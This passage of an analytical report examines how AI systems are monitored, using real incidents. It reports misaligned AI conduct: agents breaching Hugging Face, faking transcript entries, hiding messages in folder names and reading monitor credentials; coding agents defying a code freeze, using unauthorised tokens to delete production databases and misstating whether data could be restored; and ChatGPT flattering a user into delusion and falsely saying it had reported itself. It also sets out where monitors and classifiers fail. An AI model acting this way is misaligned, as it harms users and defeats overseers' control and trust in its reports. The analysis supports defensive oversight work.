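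OpenAI's strongest claim is that the current version of its expanded monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company gives no data for this, and it improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Even if the claim is right, a day's warning is much less than the two weeks OpenAI had.

There was a simpler warning sign as well. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the message board. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates from these figures how much likelier an unsolved task was to come up there than a solved one:

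(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI could have covered most of the problems by concentrating its review on about a fifth of the tasks. It published these figures after its investigation, so it's unclear how much its staff knew beforehand. AISI's case also suggests a limit to this approach. Some of its agents misbehaved after a faulty prompt led them to believe the task had no legitimate solution, but others misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve it.

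### How long other incidents took

Bouke audited 22 incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators had approved. In one of them, an OpenAI agent under evaluation reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August, 54 days later, and disclosed it on 24 September, 44 days after that. By August OpenAI was already reviewing old runs because of the Hugging Face intrusion, which may be how it found this case.

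| Case | How it came to light | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| AISI test | Alert about Tor traffic | About 3 days |
| Hugging Face, detected by the victim | Correlated security signals | About 2 to 5 days |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | Search of transcripts | 6 days |
| Hugging Face, detected by OpenAI | Security alert, then matching credentials | About 9 days |
| Australian statistics portal | Detection by OpenAI | 54 days |
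| Claude Opus 4.6 break-in | Collection of transcripts for METR | About 7 months |

Transcript review looks slow in the table mostly because nobody was doing it at the time. The security software was running throughout, while Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. A live transcript monitor might have been just as fast as the security software.

For most of the other incidents, the audit's table lists only the months of the event and the disclosure. Nineteen of the 22 incidents have both, and the median gap is three months. The longest is 11 months, for a model that uploaded files so it could cite them. These gaps include the time companies spent investigating and warning victims, so they overstate how long detection took. AISI, for comparison, published its account about a week after the alert.

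### What traffic and transcripts each miss

Traffic monitoring works whether or not the transcript is accurate. This mattered in the OpenAI case, where agents researched ways to fake their own records because they thought an automated grader would read them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that agents had successfully faked small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents made one command appear to run while another ran instead. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both could be true if the logs accurately recorded a command that did something other than what it appeared to do. In either case, a faked command that contacts an outside server still makes a real connection,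 which a network monitor can detect.

Victims also depend on this kind of evidence. Hugging Face had no access to the agents' transcripts and still noticed before OpenAI did.

But traffic monitoring is poor at spotting misuse of a permitted channel. OpenAI's agents wrote messages to each other as folder names on Artifactory, a server they were meant to use, and sent requests to the internet through the same server. Roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days, according to METR. At AISI, downloading a tool from GitHub and posting a fake review there would have looked nearly the same in network traffic.

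A transcript shows much more clearly what the agent was trying to do. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR describes agents joining even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. A monitor reading that reasoning would have had a good chance of catching them, so OpenAI's claim about its new monitor is plausible. But in a separate analysis from July 2026, AISI found that models that cheated in its cyber tests often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning.

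Transcripts also take a long time to read. METR's team had about 1,300 extremely long ones and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

Security software can also be within an agent's reach. On 19 July, less than three hours after the alert that finally exposed them, agents in OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

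The two methods work best together, when staff use traffic alerts to decide which transcripts to read first, as they did at AISI. An open route to the internet contributed to 19 of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited, so a network monitor would at least have had traffic to examine in those. The other three include the deletion of a production database in July 2025, in which the agent misused permissions on a live system. A monitor for outside connections would probably have detected nothing wrong.

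## Coding agents that destroyed data or exceeded instructions

The July 2025 deletion affected SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a service that lets people without programming skills create software by describing it. The agent did the damage during ordinary work, when nobody was testing its hacking skills or trying to misuse it, so a monitor that looks for malice would have found little.

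### Replit's agent and the code freeze

By 18 July, about a week into the project, Lemkin was complaining publicly that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and reports, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had ordered a freeze, forbidding further changes without his explicit permission. According to SaaStr, the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters.

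During the freeze, some of the agent's database queries came back empty. The agent then ran commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin discovered the loss afterward. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he tried the rollback function and it worked. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence of the cause, since the agent gave the explanation only when Lemkin asked.

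The last chance to prevent the loss came just before the first destructive command ran, and a permission rule would have been the surest way to block that command. Lemkin's test version and live app shared one database, though he hadn't realized it, so an agent that needed to change test data could also destroy real data. Replit now gives each published app its own production database. Unlike a permission rule, the freeze was only text in a conversation, and the agent broke another freeze on 20 July within seconds of Lemkin's first message of the day.

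An action classifier would probably have worked too, if its input had included Lemkin's messages. He had forbidden all changes, so the classifier wouldn't have needed to identify which data were live. Lemkin had been asking for a human approval step, which would have helped if the prompt had made clear that the command would delete live records. Otherwise, he might have approved a database command he didn't understand, since he was working without a developer and had spent more than 100 hours on the project.

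### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. He says it then searched for another access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to tell Railway, the company's cloud provider, to delete a storage volume.

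The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so those were lost too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered all the data.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything. A token limited to that job would have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. However, the tokens he describes limit access by workspace, project or environment, so one would have helped only if it excluded production.

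A classifier would have had a good chance of catching the deletion, because the command contained "volumeDelete" and Crane had not asked the agent to delete anything. Claude Code's auto mode has rules against searching for spare credentials and causing irreversible loss. It might have missed the search, since it lets agents read files without a check, but the command to Railway would have reached its classifier. This is an inference, because Crane was using a different product and nobody has published a replay of the incident with auto mode.

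A person asked to approve the deletion would have seen the volume's ID number but not its name. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and a hurried approver could have made the same guess. But Crane might well have asked why fixing a credentials problem required deleting anything.

Railway (2026) has since added a 48-hour delay before deletions through this route become final, which also makes slower monitors useful. Nobody can read an alert and respond within nine seconds, but even a daily log review would be soon enough to undo a deletion under the new delay.

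### How well people review approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they review requests more carefully when the requests are rarer and more important.

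Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone, for a total of 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so Lemkin or Crane might have been more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

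### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces the human approver with a classifier. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions the mode checks. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run without one, because the user can review and reverse them later. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and connections to outside services.

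The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons over the same information before deciding. It checks the action against more than twenty block rules, then a short list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them.

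The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own writing so that it can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, which is roughly what happened when Mythos 5's reasoning misled the offline monitor. Anthropic also removes tool results because an attacker could hide instructions in them.

### The test on 52 real actions

Anthropic tested this design on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Either the employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it later. Auto mode missed about nine of them (17%). It also wrongly blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff (0.4%).

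| | Overreaching actions missed | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The second stage therefore removes about 810 false alarms for every 10,000 calls, but it also overturns about five correct flags in the set of 52. That tradeoff seems reasonable for routine coding, where 850 interruptions would soon lead users to switch the monitor off, but it's worse for a production database.

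If one call in 1,000 overreaches, then out of 10,000 calls, auto mode would block about 8 of the 10 that overreach and about 40 harmless ones, a precision of about 17%. This is tolerable because a mistaken block usually leads only to a retry. Auto mode also brings in the user after 20 blocks in a session, even if no three are consecutive.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to compare options for what information the classifier should see, so the result may somewhat overstate the classifier's performance. However, the cases were real mistakes by an agent, which are much harder to collect than invented ones.

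Auto mode can do far worse on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test that deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions, or 81%, and blocked about 20% of the legitimate ones. Some of the overreaching actions never reached the classifier, which missed about 70% of those that did. The stress test consists of borderline cases, which may be uncommon in daily work, so its result doesn't contradict lower miss rates found elsewhere. Auto mode's denial rate also varied widely across the break-ins Anthropic replayed.

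### OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports

OpenAI reviews its own coding agents after they act. Its monitor reads the whole session, including the agent's reasoning, and the company says it covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic. More serious cases go to a human within 30 minutes, which is too slow to stop a nine-second deletion.

The monitor sorts alerts by severity. In its first five months, it raised fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, and no real session reached the highest level, which is reserved for cases such as coherent scheming, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. The behaviours OpenAI describes include disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of a model to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet.

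Some cases resemble the PocketOS incident. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites one in which GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. OpenAI also found in separate tests that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intend in coding tasks.

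OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor works is that it agreed with every employee report. The monitor also flagged problems that nobody had reported. Employee reports are a useful check because they don't depend on the monitor, and because employees know what they meant to authorize, which a transcript may not show.

But the reports cover only what employees noticed and chose to report. Suppose agents overreach 100 times, employees report 20 of those cases, and the monitor flags the same 20 plus 30 others. The monitor has caught every reported case but only half of the total. The reported cases are also likely to be the more obvious failures, such as a missing database, so they may not be representative of the rest. If employees and the monitor detect cases independently, the overlap between them can still give a rough estimate of how many both missed.

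Concealment makes detection harder. METR (2026) reviewed incidents shared by OpenAI, including some in which a model tried to get another instance to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR warns that if later models show far fewer problems, they may have learned to evade detection. A fall in alerts therefore wouldn't by itself show that models were behaving better, and employees would probably miss well-hidden problems too.

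Public complaints are another source of known failures, but they take a lot of sorting. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) started with 16,586 issues users had reported on GitHub and confirmed 547, or about 3.3%, as safety failures. Independent researchers can study these reports but, as Lim and Neo point out, have no access to the companies' internal sessions.

### Why the action alone isn't enough

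*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the risk as one of authorization rather than capability. In its example, four coding agents received the same request to tidy up a project, and three deleted an old settings file without the user's permission. Deleting old files is a normal part of tidying up, so the command itself would not have looked suspicious.

This limits any monitor that sees only the action. If the same command is authorized in one session and unauthorized in another, the monitor has to treat both alike. Across such pairs,

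recall = false positive rate

whatever threshold the developer chooses. A monitor that blocks 90% of the unauthorized commands will also block 90% of the authorized ones. Anthropic saw something like this when it tried showing its classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest overreaching actions of any it tested, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

In one case published by OpenAI, a user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them, so it chose numbers 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped programs running there and removed working files. Only the user's message shows that these were the wrong machines.

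Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested monitors on pairs of requests for the same operation, such as a refund, that differed only in the evidence of permission. One monitor, designed to detect harmful content, allowed all 80 permitted requests but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, as expected, since refunds aren't harmful content. Two other monitors, instructed to check permission, judged all 160 requests correctly.

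That is encouraging, but those monitors received a written policy and a clear record of who had approved what. Coding sessions seldom contain either. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

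A user who explicitly requests a command may not have agreed to everything it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had requested exactly those commands. One was meant to deploy a project but also overwrote source code, and the other was meant to update a database but also deleted three tables. Alexey Grigorev, who teaches the infrastructure tool Terraform, lost a live course platform in a similar way while working with Claude Code. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the software to erase the real system instead of duplicates.

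Giving a monitor more context doesn't always improve it. Anthropic's classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it also saw the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts, such as whether a project has unsaved work before a command that could discard it. OpenAI's checker for Codex does read tool results, in shortened form, and can look things up, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026).

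*Shall We Approve?* goes further by first running the command in an isolated copy and giving the approver a short report of what changed. This blocked both harmful commands, and the agent then finished each job safely. Approval typically took about three seconds, no longer than without the report.

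## ChatGPT conversations that reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts

ChatGPT conversations that harmed users often did so gradually, over days or weeks, through replies that could each be mistaken for encouragement, whereas a coding agent can destroy a database with one command.

Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT is unusually well documented. Brooks, a 47-year-old small-business owner in Canada, had no history of mental illness. Over three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a new form of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. Google's chatbot, Gemini, helped him recognize that this was false. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, then obtained the full transcript of more than a million words and tested part of it with classifiers that OpenAI had helped build.

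### Adler's test

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released the classifiers in March 2025, about two months before Brooks's conversation, as tools for research on the emotional side of ChatGPT use. As *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) explains, each classifier gives a language model one question, such as whether the chatbot's message uses a pet name. The model receives earlier messages for context, but its answer of yes, no or unsure applies only to the last one.

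The first version has 25 classifiers. Five check a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 check for narrower signs, such as a user who prefers the chatbot to friends or a chatbot that claims to be sentient. To reduce computation, they run only when a related broad classifier detects its theme. The second version has 53 classifiers and no such filter.

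Adler ran some of these classifiers on Brooks's transcript. In one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, according to Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. ChatGPT was telling Brooks he was a genius who could save the world. The agreement and uniqueness labels don't appear in the first version, so they presumably come from the second.

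Nobody designed the classifiers around Brooks, which strengthens the test. But Adler knew the outcome when he chose which classifiers to run, and with dozens available, a few might score high on almost any long, friendly conversation. A single sample also doesn't show how early the flags would have started. If ChatGPT was already agreeing with everything in the first few days, OpenAI would have had more than two weeks to step in.

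It's also unclear whether OpenAI had any flags to act on. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Zeff, however, notes that OpenAI may not have been running such classifiers on live conversations. The company had called the project with MIT a first step and hadn't committed to using the tools.

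### How often ordinary conversations trigger the classifiers

Adler's percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same two classifiers flag harmless conversations. If ChatGPT agreed with nearly everyone nearly all the time, a score of 85% would barely distinguish Brooks from other users.

The original research offers only a partial answer. Phang and colleagues ran the first version of the classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth of users triggered them regularly, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. This suggests that classifiers like these can separate a small group from everyone else. But Adler reported results from different classifiers, and he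 counted messages rather than conversations.

The researchers used the second version only in a trial in which 981 people chatted with ChatGPT for 28 days. The trial's companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), provides the closest comparison in message counts. It used another set of classifiers to look for supportive and improper behaviour in the chatbot's messages.

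| What the classifier looks for | Whose conversations | Share of ChatGPT's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming the user's uniqueness | Brooks (one sample) | Over 90% |
| Unwavering agreement | Brooks (one sample) | Over 85% |
| Empathetic response | Trial participants using text | 47% |
| Validating the user's feelings | Trial participants using text | 15% |

Empathy and validation are different from agreement, so these rates can only suggest a range. Participants also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points for empathy and 15 for validation. Suppose ordinary users get unwavering agreement about as often as validation. Then Brooks's 85% would lie

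(85 − 15.5) / 15.5 ≈ 4.5

standard deviations above the average, and the classifier would pick him out easily. If they get it as often as empathy, the result is

(85 − 47.4) / 30.6 ≈ 1.2

and, on a bell curve, roughly one user in ten would score as high. A monitor like that would bury the few people in danger under a huge number of harmless cases.

The ordinary rate may also have been higher in May 2025 than during the trial. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that the model agreed too much with Brooks, and it may have done the same with many other people. OpenAI could find out fairly cheaply by running the two classifiers on a large random sample of conversations from that month.

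Length creates another problem for monitors of this kind. Phang and colleagues usually counted a conversation as flagged if any message in it triggered the classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags each harmless message with probability p, and mistakes are independent, then the chance of at least one false flag in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, that is about 18% for 20 messages and 87% for 200. Phang and colleagues propose a correction that asks how likely a flag would be in a random sample of K messages. If m of a conversation's N messages triggered the classifier, the adjusted score is

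1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. Take a conversation of 200 messages and a sample of 10. Two stray flags give an adjusted score of about 0.10, while 170 flags, the rate in Brooks's sample, give a score of almost exactly 1. Adler's results don't have this bias, since he reported the share of messages flagged.

### Hours, doubts and complaints

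Some of the warning signs in Brooks's case could be detected without a classifier. He spent about 300 hours in the conversation over 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day. The heaviest user in the trial averaged under 28 minutes a day. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers asked participants for only five minutes a day, but 14 hours is still extreme. Phang and colleagues found that total time spent predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor they examined.

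An Atlantic article on the MIT Media Lab's site describes a lawsuit over another user, who sent ChatGPT 1,460 messages in 48 hours during a manic episode, an average of one every two minutes. A simple message counter could have raised an alarm on the first night. Programmers and writers also spend long days with ChatGPT, so a count would work better for choosing which conversations to send to a more expensive monitor than for deciding who is ill.

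Brooks also kept asking whether his discovery was real. ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times, according to a review of such cases by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. A monitor wouldn't have to judge the mathematics to detect that a user was repeatedly asking the same anxious question and getting the same answer.

When Brooks realized that the discovery was false, he told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It assured him that it had done so and that staff would review the session by hand, but it had no way to report itself. Landymore points out in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that ChatGPT also can't tell whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. The false assurance could have stopped a less persistent user from contacting anyone.

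Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. The staff sent mostly generic replies, some about personalization settings, and didn't pass the case to the company's safety team. Better handling would have come too late to spare Brooks the three weeks, but it might have led OpenAI to look for other users in the same position.

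OpenAI had received earlier warnings from users. In March 2025, about two months before Brooks's conversation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders got a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025).

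### Flags without an adequate response

Suicidal messages should be easier to detect than flattery, because users often state their intentions openly. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that he had used ChatGPT for several hours a day and that the chatbot had advised him on his means of suicide. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged and scored messages in his conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

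If the allegation is right, a more accurate classifier might have changed very little. OpenAI would have needed a rule for what happens after repeated flags, such as ending the conversation, sending it to a human reviewer or contacting a parent. Monitoring also has to combine scores across messages, because a system that scores each message separately can produce many warnings without detecting that they are part of one worsening situation.

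Another case shows that a safeguard can activate and still fail to prevent a death. In April 2025 Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder, told ChatGPT that he planned to provoke the police into shooting him. The first replies appeared to encourage him. Then the safety filters activated, and ChatGPT urged him to get help. Police shot him dead the same day, after his father called them hoping to get him a psychiatric evaluation. Nolan reports that Taylor charged at the officers with a knife. If the filters had activated earlier, they might have prevented those first replies, but by the time they did, a change in ChatGPT's tone was probably not enough to prevent his death.

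OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in long chats, which is an argument for monitors separate from the chatbot. The chatbot responds to everything that came before, whereas a classifier that reads only the latest few messages works the same way however long the chat gets. But such a classifier misses what built up earlier, so it would be better suited to the explicit messages in Taylor's case than to the slow escalation in Brooks's.

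### The update that flattered everyone

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) covers the release and the harms that followed. The update had passed OpenAI's checks, and the company released it despite misgivings among its human testers. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company hadn't run the right tests. He says it should have tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them regardless of the facts. One such test would present a bad idea twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the model's responses. The model would fail if it praised the idea only when it was the user's.

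The classifiers from the MIT project could have served the same purpose, and OpenAI had released them a month before the update. They may be better at this than at finding users in danger. If a classifier flags a large share of all conversations, it can't pick out the person who needs help, but a jump in that share after an update is a clear sign that the model has changed. Suppose a behaviour appears in 15% of replies from the old model and 20% from the new one. With one reply from each of 1,000 separate conversations per model, the difference is

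0.05 / √(0.15 × 0.85 / 1,000 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) ≈ 2.9

standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. Nobody has published such a comparison for the April update, so how clearly it would have failed is a guess.

Even if the update had failed a test, someone at OpenAI would have had to be willing to delay the release, and the company had already gone ahead despite its testers' doubts. A test score might have been harder to dismiss than a feeling that something was off. But stopping this update wouldn't have ended the problem. Brooks's conversation took place in May, after the update was withdrawn, with a version of GPT-4o that was still available.

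### Monitoring a conversation as it grows

To detect harm that develops slowly, a monitor needs some of the earlier conversation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a monitor that detects signs that a user is forming a one-sided personal bond with a chatbot. During the conversation, a large language model judges each user message and then each reply, using the whole preceding dialogue and repeating each judgment several times.

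The drawback is the amount of computation required. In a conversation of 5,000 messages averaging 200 words, a monitor that rereads everything at each step would process about 2.5 billion words, or 2,500 times the length of the transcript. That makes the method impractical for someone like Brooks unless the monitor works from summaries or checks only occasionally.

Scoring each reply once and tracking the share flagged among the latest 200 would take much less computation. If the alarm went off at 70%, or 140 flagged replies, and ChatGPT agreed unconditionally in 85% of its replies from the start, the alarm would come after about 165 replies. The user who sent 1,460 messages in 48 hours would have reached that point in under six hours. Whether 70% is a sensible threshold depends on how often ChatGPT agrees unconditionally in ordinary conversations, which Adler's test doesn't include.

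Researchers outside the companies rarely have real conversations to test such monitors on, so some simulate them. A team that included MIT researchers had language models play the users in 18 publicly reported cases where a chatbot had worsened someone's symptoms. The team has ground truth because it decides which simulated users are ill. Simulation is a reasonable first step, though a model acting out psychosis may be easier to spot than a person who is hiding it or doesn't recognize it.

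The choice of chatbot also matters. 404 Media reported on a study in which researchers tested several chatbots with a simulated delusional user called Lee. Grok and Gemini did worst, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more restrained. Gemini treated Lee's family as a threat to his bond with the chatbot. Yet Gemini also helped Brooks see through his delusion, perhaps because it assessed his claims without three weeks of earlier agreement in the conversation. If so, regularly submitting a user's central claim to a model without the conversation history might be a useful monitoring technique, although nobody seems to have tested this on Brooks's transcript.

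OpenAI has since started looking for signs of distress across its whole service. In October 2025 it estimated that each week 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% express suicidal intent and 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people. The Pulitzer Center reports that OpenAI has since said the estimates are uncertain and could change significantly.

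Outsiders can't easily check these figures. Georgetown Law (2025) criticized OpenAI for not explaining in detail how it identified the conversations and for warning that future figures may not be comparable. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, objected more generally that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. The estimates do show that OpenAI now has some way to recognize these conversations well enough to count them.

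Responding to these users is much harder than counting them. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 560,000 people, OpenAI would need about 2,300 full-time reviewers for possible psychosis and mania alone, so it makes sense that the company's main response is automatic. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that switches to a better-suited model during a conversation when a message shows acute distress. This is gentler than blocking, and a false alarm barely affects the user. But the document gives no error rates, and "acute distress" would poorly describe Brooks for much of his three weeks, when he believed he was making history.

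Parents who link their account to a teenager's may also get an alert if OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. The alert brings in someone who can act outside the chat, which the router can't do. The document describes nothing similar for adults such as Brooks and Taylor, and OpenAI refers users to the police only if they seem to threaten other people.

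## The Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account

In June 2025 OpenAI reviewed a user's conversations about gun violence, banned the account and decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had identified the shooter eight months before the attack, so better detection on that first account would have changed little.

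### From the flag to the attack

An automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. Mother Jones (2026) reports that a group of employees debated the referral before company leaders decided against it.

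After the ban, the shooter opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it didn't know about until after the attack. On 10 February, the 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were hurt.

OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later. It found the second account after the shooter's name became public and gave that to the police too.

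### The threshold and how it changed

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February. She wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account, which was its threshold for a referral.

The reviewers may have applied this rule correctly. The attack was eight months away, and the shooter may not have decided on it yet. Requiring an imminent threat makes sense when deciding whether to send police, but it excludes the early warnings that leave the most time to help someone.

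In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI published a summary of its policy, which still required an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The policy excluded self-harm cases for privacy reasons. That exclusion is awkward because, as Mother Jones points out, suicidal intent is a core factor in many mass shootings, and the shooter had a history of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. But in April 2026 OpenAI still described the standard for referral as an "imminent and credible risk".

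### Would OpenAI refer the account today?

O'Leary claims in the letter that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. OpenAI hasn't supported this claim with data or published the conversations, and whoever re-examined them presumably knew that the user had gone on to kill eight people. The criteria are so flexible that it would be easy to conclude afterward that the case met them.

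The claim is still plausible because some employees wanted to refer the account even under the stricter rule, and they could well have prevailed under a looser one.

The claim leaves open how many other accounts the new rule would refer. OpenAI could test this by mixing the shooter's conversations with those of other users it banned over violence, removing the names, and asking reviewers who don't know the case to decide which ones to refer. The new rule would look very good if they chose hers and only a few others. If they chose half of them, the claim would be true but not very impressive, because attackers are so rare that nearly all of those referrals would concern people who were never going to attack anyone.

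The only published count is more than 200 OpenAI referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. With more than 800 million users, that is about one referral for every four million, so either the threshold for referral is still high or the monitors bring few possible cases to a reviewer's attention. The count is of limited help because OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country or outcome. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company also left out how many accounts it had banned.

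OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. The first will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI had already changed its rules by February, so unless it adds older figures, the first report won't show how much the change increased referrals.

O'Leary says OpenAI worked with experts on the new criteria "several months" before her letter, so it may have adopted them before the attack. If it did, it could have applied them to users it had already banned over violence. That would have taken only an offline monitor and a few reviewers, because banned accounts are a tiny fraction of the total. By O'Leary's account of the rules, this review would have led to a referral. Nothing in her letter suggests that OpenAI reviewed those accounts again.

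### Who made the decision

In a suit described by Courthouse News, the victims' lawyers claim that about a dozen employees saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and suggested contacting the police, but that OpenAI's leaders refused. In thirty further complaints, filed on 2 September 2026, they allege that the public relations and policy team overruled the investigators.

OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations plays no part in these decisions.

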